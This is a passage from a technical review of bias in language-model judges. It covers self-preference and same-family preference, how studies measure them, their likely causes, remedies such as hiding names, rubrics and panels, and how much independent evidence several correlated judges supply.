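The judges also seem to favour the other model from their own provider. They ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues do not treat this as separate evidence of family preference, because the average includes each judge's own answer. But if judges favoured only their own answers, including the other model's answers would roughly halve the figure, to about 0.6. If every pair of judge and answer counts equally, the two averages imply that judges rank the other model's answers about 1.2 positions higher than judges from other families do. Replacing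 a judge with another model from the same provider would then remove little of the bias.

### Family preference in pairwise comparisons

Awuni and colleagues measured family preference directly, since no judge scored its own answers. In their crossed design, judges from each of four open-weight model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared every pair of those families on the same prompts.

They call a candidate's average result with a given judge its support, with a tie worth half a win. Each comparison shares out exactly one point, so the four candidates' support from any judge always averages 0.5. The support that judge family j gives candidate family c is therefore:

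P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is the candidate's general strength, and γ_jc is the extra support it gets from judge j. The strengths of the four families sum to zero.

The natural measure of bias compares the judge's support for its own family f with its average support for the other three. In a table with one row per judge, this comparison runs along a row:

row measure = P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the other candidates = 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff)

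The strength b_f is still in the result, so a strong family makes its judge look biased. The alternative runs down a column, keeping the candidate and changing the judge:

column measure = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judges = 4/3 × γ_ff

The strength now appears in both terms and cancels. The factor is 4/3 because the extra amounts also add up to zero across the four judges, so the extra amounts for the other three average −γ_ff/3.

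| Family | Support from own judge | Average support from other judges | Row measure (points) | Column measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

Qwen appears heavily biased and Yi unbiased under the row measure, but the column measure shows them favouring their own families equally. The row measure differs because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Its correlation with the candidates' strength, estimated from all the pairwise results, was 0.95, compared with −0.24 for the column measure. Correlations across four families are rough, but the algebra leads to the same conclusion. A judge's support always averages 0.5, so the row measure depends only on the support the judge gives its own family and is therefore a win rate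 in another form.

The column measure averages 6.7 percentage points across the four families, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Differences in answer quality, as judged by humans, did not explain this result. Two annotators, who did not know which model had written which answer, agreed on 266 of 400 pairs. Adding their verdicts to the statistical model barely changed the family effect, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. Since the annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs, small differences in quality could still contribute to the effect.

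The direction of the preference is more certain than its size. Awuni and colleagues tried 72 combinations of prompts, judge sizes and rules for ties, and all of them gave positive estimates, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen judge lowered the main estimate from 6.7 to 3.7 points.

The judges tended to pick whichever answer came first, which probably hides some of the preference. Many pairs changed winner when the order was swapped, and these count as ties, which add nothing to the measure. Among the pairs that kept the same winner in both orders, the preference was 21.1 points. That figure is not a better estimate, though, because Qwen was the most consistent judge and so contributes more of those pairs.

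Replacing a panel balanced across the four families with one in which a judge shared a family with one of the two candidates changed the outcome in 18.5% of comparisons. Any change of judges would alter some outcomes, especially with judges this sensitive to order, so family preference accounts for only part of the 18.5%. Even so, a 6.7-point preference is large compared with the gaps between models on a leaderboard. It exceeds eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in AlpacaEval's top ten, where the median gap is 1.09 points.

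### Using human scores as the reference

A researcher with human ratings can test a judge without a crossed panel. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts and had three trained people score each answer on up to six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness. The same nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, then acted as judges. A regression splits each judge's score into parts:

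judge's score = α + δ_j + β_j × S + γ_j × own + λ_F × family + η_d + ε

S is the average human score for the answer. δ_j is the judge's general strictness or leniency, and β_j measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ_j is the self-preference. "Family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote the answer, so λ_F is the family preference. The remaining terms are a common starting level (α), an adjustment for each quality (η_d) and the unexplained part (ε).

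In one of their simulated examples, a judge has a β of 0.8 and a γ of 0.25, and the other terms are zero. If people score two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own. The β term matters because some judges compress the scale, scoring all weak answers higher than people do. If such a judge writes weak answers, it will overrate those too, and a simple subtraction would make this look like self-preference.

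GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

Most of these effects were small. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, where 1 is the maximum, and the self-preference was around 0.02. But the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was also about 0.02, so using a judge from either company could have determined which model scored higher.

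The method assumes that a judge's preferences differ from people's only in its preference for its own answers. If a judge favours long answers more than people do, and also writes long answers, the regression will count the extra points as self-preference. Those points still distort the ranking, but they come from a preference for length. Spiliopoulou and colleagues added a correction for length and found almost no change.

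Random errors in the human scores make the regression correct too little for quality, so a judge that does write better answers can look biased. This is a concern here because agreement between the raters was low on some qualities. The researchers checked for this by removing one model family from the analysis at a time and using its judges' scores in place of the human ones, and the main conclusions held.

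### Small and null results

Some studies find little or no self-preference. For the benchmark *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo and colleagues compared three judges on five candidates, as described earlier. They subtracted each judge's average leniency from the scores it gave its own provider's models. That average included the scores for those same models, so the method understates any preference. The last column of this table shows the result recalculated from their published scores, with leniency measured only on other providers' candidates.

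| Judge | Candidate from the same provider | Published excess (points) | Recalculated excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | −0.80 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.38 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | +1.09 | +1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5 | −0.44 | −0.2 |

The values are still small, and their signs are mixed. The largest, 1.3 points, amounts to seven of the 522 questions. Any two judges disagreed on about 3% of the answers, so chance alone could move the difference between their scores for one candidate by about 1.5 points in either direction. The appendix concludes that the benchmark is too small to detect any self-preference, which is more accurate than the main text's conclusion that there is none. The data do rule out a preference of five or ten points for these pairs.

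Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026), in *FaithfulBench*, report the opposite, a self-preference that they call small but real. Their benchmark tests whether a model's advice on moral dilemmas respects the user's religion, on a scale from −1 to +1. Gemini 3.6 Flash was both a judge and a candidate, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the second judge. When the user had not mentioned a religion, the average scores were:

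| Candidate | Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.477 | +0.479 | −0.002 |
| Inkling | +0.470 | +0.430 | +0.040 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.358 | +0.345 | +0.013 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.119 | +0.087 | +0.032 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.260 | −0.261 | +0.001 |

The claim that Gemini favours itself is based on Gemini scoring itself 0.032 higher than Claude Opus 4.8 did. But the gap between the two judges was even larger for Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, which Gemini also scored higher. For the three candidates from neither judge's provider, Gemini's scores were 0.018 higher on average. Subtracting that average leaves an excess of 0.014, less than 1% of the scale. With only two judges, we also can't tell whether Gemini scores itself too high or Claude Opus 4.8 scores Gemini too low. Either way, the ranking doesn't change,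 because Gemini is more than 0.2 points from its nearest rival with both judges.

A judge can also favour its own family without affecting a study's main result. In *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), six models play a version of Twenty Questions. Each model is told which problem a research paper addresses and tries to discover the paper's solution by asking up to 100 yes-or-no questions. Three judges, each from the same family as one of the six models, rate the final guess from 1 to 10.

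After a correction for general leniency, all three judges favoured their own family: Qwen3.6 by 0.17 points, Gemma 4 by 0.30 and GPT-OSS by 0.33. But the study's main conclusion was about the difference in score between two kinds of game. Both began with a survey of possible approaches, which included the paper's central idea in one kind and a decoy in its place in the other. Gao and colleagues subtracted the score with the decoy from the score with the idea. The same judges scored both kinds, so the subtraction cancels any constant preference for a candidate, as it does a judge's strictness.

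To check that it did, they recalculated each candidate's gain without the judge from its own family. The largest change was 0.08 points, for GPT-OSS, whose gain rose from 1.08 to 1.16. The order of the six candidates' gains stayed the same. GPT-5.4's gain, the smallest, fell from 0.16 to 0.11, so the conclusion is weakest for that model.

Leaving out a judge works well here only because the result is a difference. Applying the same method to the scores would cause the strictness problem described earlier. Gemma 4 rated its own family's guesses 1.51 points above the average of the other two judges, so removing it would lower that candidate's panel score by about 0.50 points (1.51 / 3). Only 0.10 points of that drop would be due to self-preference, and the rest to leniency.

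### Why the estimates differ

Studies disagree partly because they measure in different units. A rise of 1.22 positions among eight answers means beating 1.22 more of the other seven, which raises the win rate by 17 percentage points. That is well above the 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues found, though they counted inconsistent pairs as ties, which lowers their figure.

The same preference looks much smaller in scores than in ranks. In the medical study, averaging the score bias over all eight judges cancels their differences in strictness and leaves 0.17 points, or about 3% of the scale from 0 to 5. The same judges moved the same answers by 17% of the possible range of ranks. These figures are compatible because five of the eight models had average scores within 0.25 points of each other, so a bonus of 0.17 points can lift an answer past several competitors. A preference therefore matters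 more when the candidates' scores are close.

The task also affects the size of the bias. With the same eight judges, the bias in consultations was half as large as in single answers. Awuni and colleagues found a family preference of 3.9 points on one source of prompts and 7.7 on the other two combined. In *Play Favorites*, most judges favoured themselves more on open questions than on text summaries.

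Judges probably have less room to favour their own provider when they have something definite to check answers against. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* and *RE-SEARCH* the judges had the correct answer, and in *FaithfulBench* they had written guidance for each dilemma. The medical judges and those in Awuni and colleagues' study had neither. This could explain why some studies found larger effects than others, but the studies also used different judges and measures, so comparing them cannot show how much a reference answer helps.

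The choice of judges alone could reverse a study's conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias was nine times that of Qwen 3.8 27B on the same questions, so a study that used only the Qwen model might have found no bias.

Finally, a small study can miss a real preference. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with a 90% chance of detecting the effect, the number of items needed is roughly:

n = (3.24 / d)²

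Here d is the size of the preference divided by the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between judges. Detecting a preference with d of 0.3 takes about 117 items, close to the 119 that Ansari and colleagues calculated before their study. With d of 0.1, it takes about 1,050. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the differences between two judges have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so a preference of one point would correspond to d of about 0.06. Detecting it would take more than 3,000 questions, six times as many as the benchmark contains. A paper that reports no self-preference should therefore state the smallest preference it could have detected.

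## Why judges favour familiar text and which remedies work

A remedy for self-preference works only if it acts on the cause. For example, hiding the candidates' names helps only if the names affect the judges' judgements. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one can apply at once. A judge may recognise its own text, find that text easier to predict, or share training data with the candidate. It may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better.

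### Recognising its own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether three models could tell their own texts from others. The models did better than chance, and were almost perfect after extra training. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own texts better or worse, self-preference changed roughly in proportion.

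Training a judge to change how well it recognises its own text gives stronger evidence than a correlation. But the training could also have changed other things, such as how familiar the judge found its own wording. Early tests of this kind also had trouble distinguishing bias from real differences in quality, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out.

The judges in Awuni and colleagues' study never scored their own answers but still favoured those of related models, so judges' recognition of their own text cannot fully explain the bias. They might have mistaken a related model's text for their own or responded to something the two models share.

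### Finding the text predictable

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to a judge model. Awuni and colleagues did this for the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others. This means the judge typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 50% (e^−0.69) in answers from its own family and about 25% (e^−1.38) in the others.

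They then added this predictability to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length. Sharing a family with the judge raised a candidate's odds of support by about 35% before the addition and about 12% after it. In log-odds, the family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

We cannot conclude that predictability causes 61% of family preference. Suppose a provider trains its models to write cautious, well-organised answers and to favour such answers when judging. This training would make answers from the same model family both more predictable to the judge and higher-scoring, even if predictability itself did not affect the scores. Predictability may also partly measure a quality that the judge is right to reward. In addition, adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons.

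A better test would reword an answer to make it more or less predictable without changing its meaning, then check whether the judge's verdict changes. Awuni and colleagues recommend a similar experiment but have not run it.

Other results also suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that self-preference was more closely related to a judge's ability to recognise its own text, and to answer length, than to predictability.

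Some judges even prefer other models' answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 20 models pairs of answers that two reference judges had scored almost equally. They measured how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and compared this with a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Nine of the 20 models fell below their baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may undervalue its own answers, or the reference judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, may have overrated them.

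### Sharing training data or behaviour

Companies often train a new model on text written by an existing one. If the existing model or a related one later judges the new model, it may favour answers that resemble its own. Li, Sun and colleagues named this problem in *Preference Leakage* (2025) and found that each judge they tested favoured the model trained on its data. The effect was stronger for smaller models and hardest to detect on subjective questions.

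Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found a similar pattern in image captions. Twelve models captioned 4,500 images and scored each other's captions. LLaVA-1.5 favoured the captions of two successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. After a correction for judges' strictness, its scores for them were 1.40 and 1.30 standard deviations above the average judge's. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and one of its components, and LLaVA-OneVision learned partly from descriptions that a LLaVA-NeXT model had written.

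Judges may also favour models that merely behave like them, as Goel and colleagues reported in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Models from different companies can be similar in this way. In the caption study, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other. Koyama and colleagues cannot say why, because outsiders don't know enough about how the companies trained the models.

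In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found further evidence that training data contributes to self-preference. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same conversations, and both then showed less self-preference when judging each other's answers against their own. Shared training probably made the two models' answers more alike, which reduced each judge's preference for its own.

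### Writing better answers, and repeating mistakes

Some self-preference is justified, because a judge's own answer is sometimes the better one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks whose answers could be checked. Eleven judges each compared their own answers with those of the same seven candidates. The judges that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8, and they were usually right. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, that choice was right 96.6% of the time.

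But when Qwen2.5 72B's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's in 100 pairs where only one answer is correct. Its own answer is correct in 96 pairs, and it chooses that answer in 95 of them. In the other four pairs, it chooses its own wrong answer three times. It is then right in 95 of the 98 cases where it chooses itself, or 97%, even though it chooses its own answer 75% of the time when that answer is wrong.

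A judge model may accept its own wrong answer because it repeats the mistake when judging, rather than because it favours its own work. A judge that calculates 7 × 8 as 54 would accept 54 from any model. To test for favouritism, a researcher has to check whether the judge accepts its own errors more readily than other models' errors.

Pombal and colleagues made this comparison with twelve models as judges and criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". They measured how often each judge wrongly marked a failed criterion as met. They divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its rate on unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was a test that the code had to pass, eight of the twelve judges were clearly above 1. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, eleven were above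 1, but only two clearly so.

GPT-5 had the highest ratio on LiveCodeBench, about 20. This is partly because it judged about 97% of all the tests correctly and rarely passed another model's faulty code, which made the ratio's denominator small. Its own failures might also be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the problems by how often all twelve judges got them right. The ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but it was zero in the easiest.

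This check does not rule out errors specific to GPT-5. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing the code, it may misread it the same way when judging the code. Either a preference or a repeated mistake would make the benchmark score too high, but the remedies differ. Running the tests would expose a misreading, but changing the style of the code would not.

### What the remedies achieve

The table shows self-preference before and after several changes. The studies use different measures, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

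| Change | Study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the candidates' names | Ansari and colleagues | 1.15 positions | 1.24 positions |
| Give the judge a rubric | Ansari and colleagues | 1.26 positions | 1.22 positions |
| Rewrite both answers in one style (judge: Llama 3.1 8B) | Chen, Wang and colleagues | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Rewrite both answers in one style (judge: Qwen2.5 72B) | Chen, Wang and colleagues | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |
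| Compare answers one criterion at a time (judge: LongCat-Flash-Chat) | Yang, Hu and colleagues | 31 points | 9 points |
| Replace GPT-4o with a panel of five models | Koyama and colleagues | 1.08 standard deviations | 0.15 standard deviations |

**Hiding names.** In the medical study, showing the judges who had written each answer reduced their bias towards their own answers by about 8%. Claude Opus 5 was the only judge that showed a clear change individually. The judges must therefore be responding mostly to the answers themselves. Hiding names is still sensible, since a famous model's name may affect a judge's scores, but it doesn't protect against self-preference.

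**Rubrics.** The same judges reranked the answers to 100 of the questions without the five scoring criteria. They agreed with their earlier rankings on 91.5% of pairs, and the bias barely changed. Those criteria were broad, but Pombal and colleagues found that narrow, objective criteria don't remove the bias either.

The judging format seems to matter more. On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than when the judge checked criteria or gave a single score. Pairwise comparison places the judge's own answer next to another model's, which may make its own easier to recognise.

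The bias also depends on what the criteria cover. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has more than 48,000 criteria, many of them subjective. On it, GPT-5 scored itself almost 5 points out of 100 higher than a majority vote of five judges did, after a correction for leniency. The bias was strongest for criteria on communication and emergency referrals, and it was also stronger for criteria that subtract points. Someone with time to check only part of a rubric by hand could start with these. On IFEval, dropping the criteria on which judges often disagreed also reduced the bias, but in a medical benchmark this could remove the difficult questions that matter most.

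**Comparing one criterion at a time.** Yang, Hu and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased judges. Most of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%. The other three judges' bias must have fallen by about 10 to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure.

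Studies conflict on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces a judge's self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges defended fewer of their own wrong answers when they first reasoned step by step. Models trained to reason at length did best, although their different training may also have contributed. But Yang, Hu and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes increased self-preference on open-ended questions, and Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning on IFEval. Reasoning may help a judge find an error in a calculation without changing which writing style it favours. The IFEval result doesn't fit this explanation well, since IFEval's criteria are checkable, but most judges in that test showed little self-preference to begin with.

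Chen, Wang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite both models' answers in the same style, either attractive or humorous. The bias fell but did not disappear, so style explains some of it and content may explain the rest. The smaller changes could be due to chance, because the test had only 500 prompts.

Rewriting is more useful for finding the cause of a bias than for producing final scores, because the judge no longer scores what the candidate wrote. The rewriting model may correct an error or introduce one. The researchers checked that the rewritten answers kept their meaning by comparing numerical summaries of the texts, which could easily miss a changed drug dose. The rewriting model also adds another provider to the comparison.

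Giving the judge a reference answer doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. When Koyama and colleagues added human-written captions as references, GPT-4o's self-preference score fell from 1.08 to 0.55, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 1.84 to 2.64.

These scores are hard to interpret because they measure how far a judge's rating of its own captions is from the other judges' ratings, in standard deviations across judges. If references bring all the judges' ratings closer together, the same bonus produces a higher score. With twelve judges, the score also can't exceed about 3.3, so InternVL2.5, which scored about 3.0 both with and without references, had little room to rise. References may well help more when only one answer is correct, as in a calculation, than when many descriptions of an image would be good, but the caption study can't show this.

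**Statistical correction.** A researcher can estimate how many extra points each judge gives its own provider's candidate and subtract them. After this correction, all three judges in the earlier invented table put A 4 points ahead of B and B 6 points ahead of C. The outside judges had already given the same gaps, so the correction adds no new evidence about the candidates. It is useful mainly when a later run can use only a judge from one candidate's provider, and then only if the task and the judge's version stay the same.

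No standard deduction would work for every judge, because some judges underrate their own answers. A correction can also leave other preferences in place. Yang, Hu and colleagues intend their baseline to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers. But the baseline uses each pair of other models' answers twice, counting the result for one answer and then for the other. A preference for length raises the longer answer's result and lowers the shorter one's by the same amount, so it cancels out of the baseline. The preference still affects the result when the judge compares its own long answers with shorter ones, so it can still be mistaken for self-preference, as in the regression on human scores.

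**Using a panel.** Koyama and colleagues combined five judges, with weights fitted to human ratings. Compared with GPT-4o alone, the panel agreed with people slightly better on one set of captions and slightly worse on another. Its bias is probably somewhat higher than the table shows, because they picked the version of the panel with the smallest bias. A panel of GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 had a higher bias score, 1.31, than GPT-4o alone, so adding a strongly biased judge can increase bias. Pombal and colleagues also found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without removing it. The judges' accuracy mattered more than the variety of families.

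### Leaving out the provider's own judge

The most direct remedy is to compare two candidates using only outside judges. This removes a judge's preference for its own answers and its family's, whatever the cause. It also stops a model from approving its own misreadings, though an outside judge that shares them may still approve them.

The rule is based on who made the candidate, so it doesn't account for what the candidate learned from others. DeepSeek, for example, made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Meta's Llama on text from its R1 model. If a researcher treats the result as a DeepSeek model, a Llama judge counts as an outside judge even though it shares the candidate's base model. If the researcher treats it as a Llama model, a DeepSeek judge counts as outside even though the candidate learned from DeepSeek's text.

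The caption study included four models built on Qwen, among them Molmo from the Allen Institute for AI. Nine of the 12 scores these models gave each other were higher than the average judge's, compared with about six expected by chance. This is only weak evidence of a shared preference, but a rule based on company names would not have prompted anyone to look for one.

A safer rule is to list each candidate's base model and any known sources of its training text, and to treat judges from any of those providers as involved. Where a provider doesn't publish this information, the researcher can calculate the excess for every pair of judge and candidate, including pairs from different providers. If, after allowing for leniency, one outside judge rates a candidate far higher than the others do, the researcher should report the comparison with and without that judge.

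If a judge is open-weight, the researcher can run a further check by measuring how predictable each candidate's answers are to the judge. A candidate with unusually predictable answers is worth examining more closely, although predictability alone doesn't prove that it shares training data with the judge. Neither check would reveal a preference that all the judges share, for instance because they were all trained on the same model's text.

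## How much independent evidence several judges supply

When three judges from different providers all prefer candidate A, their agreement usually amounts to fewer than three independent pieces of evidence, because the judges tend to make some of the same mistakes.

### The jury theorem

The hope that a panel will be more accurate than a single judge goes back to the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose each juror is right more often than wrong on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, so one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority vote then becomes more accurate as the jury grows, and approaches certainty.

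If judges err independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78.4% of the time. That is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%). A majority vote of nine is right 90.1% of the time.

The theorem also implies that a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge when each judge is right less than half the time. On a type of question that each judge gets right 30% of the time, a majority of nine is right 9.9% of the time.

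How much a majority vote improves on a single judge depends on how independent the judges' errors are. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and always made the same mistakes, their majority would also be right 70% of the time.

### Counting effective votes

To measure how far judges' errors overlap, a researcher needs items with known answers. Each verdict counts as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The researcher calculates the correlation between these numbers for every pair of judges and averages it over the pairs. With k judges and an average correlation of r:

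effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula follows from how much averaging reduces error. If each judge's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the average error of k judges has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average error of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

With r = 0.39, three judges count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.39) ≈ 1.7 independent votes, and nine count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2. As the panel grows, the number rises toward a limit of 1/r, or about 2.6.

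| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.05 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.05 |

The last column shows roughly what happens when one judge votes repeatedly. Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from the same judge on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. For their Qwen3 judges, the errors in these repeated verdicts had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. For judges from another provider, MiniMax, the correlations were about 0.7, so five votes from one of those judges were worth about 1.3 independent votes.

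### Nine judges from seven families

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine judges from seven model families. The main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the judge decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

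Each judge was wrong on 28 to 36% of the items. If the judges' errors were independent and the items equally difficult, all nine judges would have been right on about 29 items and all nine wrong on none. They were all right on 290 items and all wrong on 51. Differences in difficulty explain only some of this clustering, because the average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled the errors among items of similar difficulty.

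The panel gave a unanimous answer on 319 items and was right on 90.9% of them. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is therefore a useful sign that an answer is right, but the 9% error rate on unanimous items is far above the roughly 0.02% that Kohli calculated for independent judges.

A majority vote of all nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

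Choosing judges from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from an average of about 0.44 for two judges from the same company to 0.39. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46.

### When a panel beats a single judge

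These results seem to conflict with those of Verga and colleagues, whose panel of three small models outperformed GPT-4. In their tests on factual questions, the judges decided whether an answer matched a reference. The table shows agreement with human verdicts, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Questions | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
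| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but it barely beat its own best member on two of them and did no better on the third. GPT-4 was not the best judge for this task, partly because of its prompt. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its agreement on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel had a clearer advantage when the judges ranked chatbots. Its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.917, compared with 0.883 for its best members, but covered only a few models.

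Kohli reconciles the two studies by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge. Their main comparison was actually with GPT-4, but comparing panels with the average judge helps explain why they succeed in some studies and not in others. Two more studies show this more clearly. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, used seven models with three prompts each to check facts about products in an online shop. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had judges from seven companies decide whether programs were correct. The averages for Kohli and Shu come from their published figures for each judge.

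| Study | Judges | Effective votes | Average judge | Best judge | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 2.2 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 21 | 2.6 | 88.0% | 92.1% | 95.2% |
| Shu | 7 | 2.6 | 73.7% | 87.2% | 82.4% |

All three panels beat their average member, by 4.5 to 9 points. Whether a panel also beats its best member depends partly on how much better that member is than the others. Shu's best judge was 13 points better than the average, and the majority vote diluted its verdicts with those of much weaker judges. The number of effective votes doesn't determine the result, since it is the same for the panel that beat its best member and the one that scored five points below its best member.

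Scarinci and colleagues accepted a product's original label without review whenever the panel agreed with it, so their figures overstate the panel's accuracy. An expert who checked 400 of those labels overturned 12. In Shu's study, 80.4% of the programs were correct, so a judge that approved every program would have scored only two percentage points below the panel on accuracy.

The best judge may differ from task to task. In Kohli's study, it was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. A researcher can identify the best judge only by comparing the judges with human labels or other known answers. Without these, a panel is a reasonable way to avoid relying on a poor judge by accident.

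### Whether the results apply to benchmark grading

Kohli's sentence-pair task differs from most benchmark grading because the texts are short, only two or three answers are possible, and the sample deliberately includes many items on which people disagree. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority readings. But the nine judges had only 2.7 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity isn't the main reason the number is low. They had 2.0 effective votes when they chose between two chatbot answers, a task closer to ordinary benchmark grading.

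Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested four judges on 5,003 pairs of an answer and a rubric criterion, taken from seven benchmarks with human verdicts, including HealthBench. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The judges' median verdict was never clearly better than the best single judge's.

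On all seven sets of items with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human raters. For chatbot replies, the average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human raters, where 1 is perfect. On 84 errors that Jev made with high confidence, the other three judges gave the same answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent.

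Some of these shared errors may come from the rubrics. The researchers wrote rubrics for the judges, while the human raters followed each benchmark's original instructions. If the raters used conventions that the rubrics left out, every judge would miss them. The researchers could fix that by improving the rubrics, but not by adding judges.

When a benchmark compares two candidates, A and B, shared errors that affect both equally cancel out, just as a judge's strictness does. The independence of the judges' evidence therefore depends on how far they share errors that favour one candidate. Kohli's effective votes don't measure this, but a researcher with human scores can, by calculating each judge's error in the gap between A and B on every item and using the correlation between the judges' errors as r. The result could be higher or lower than the figure for single verdicts.

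### Why judges make the same mistakes

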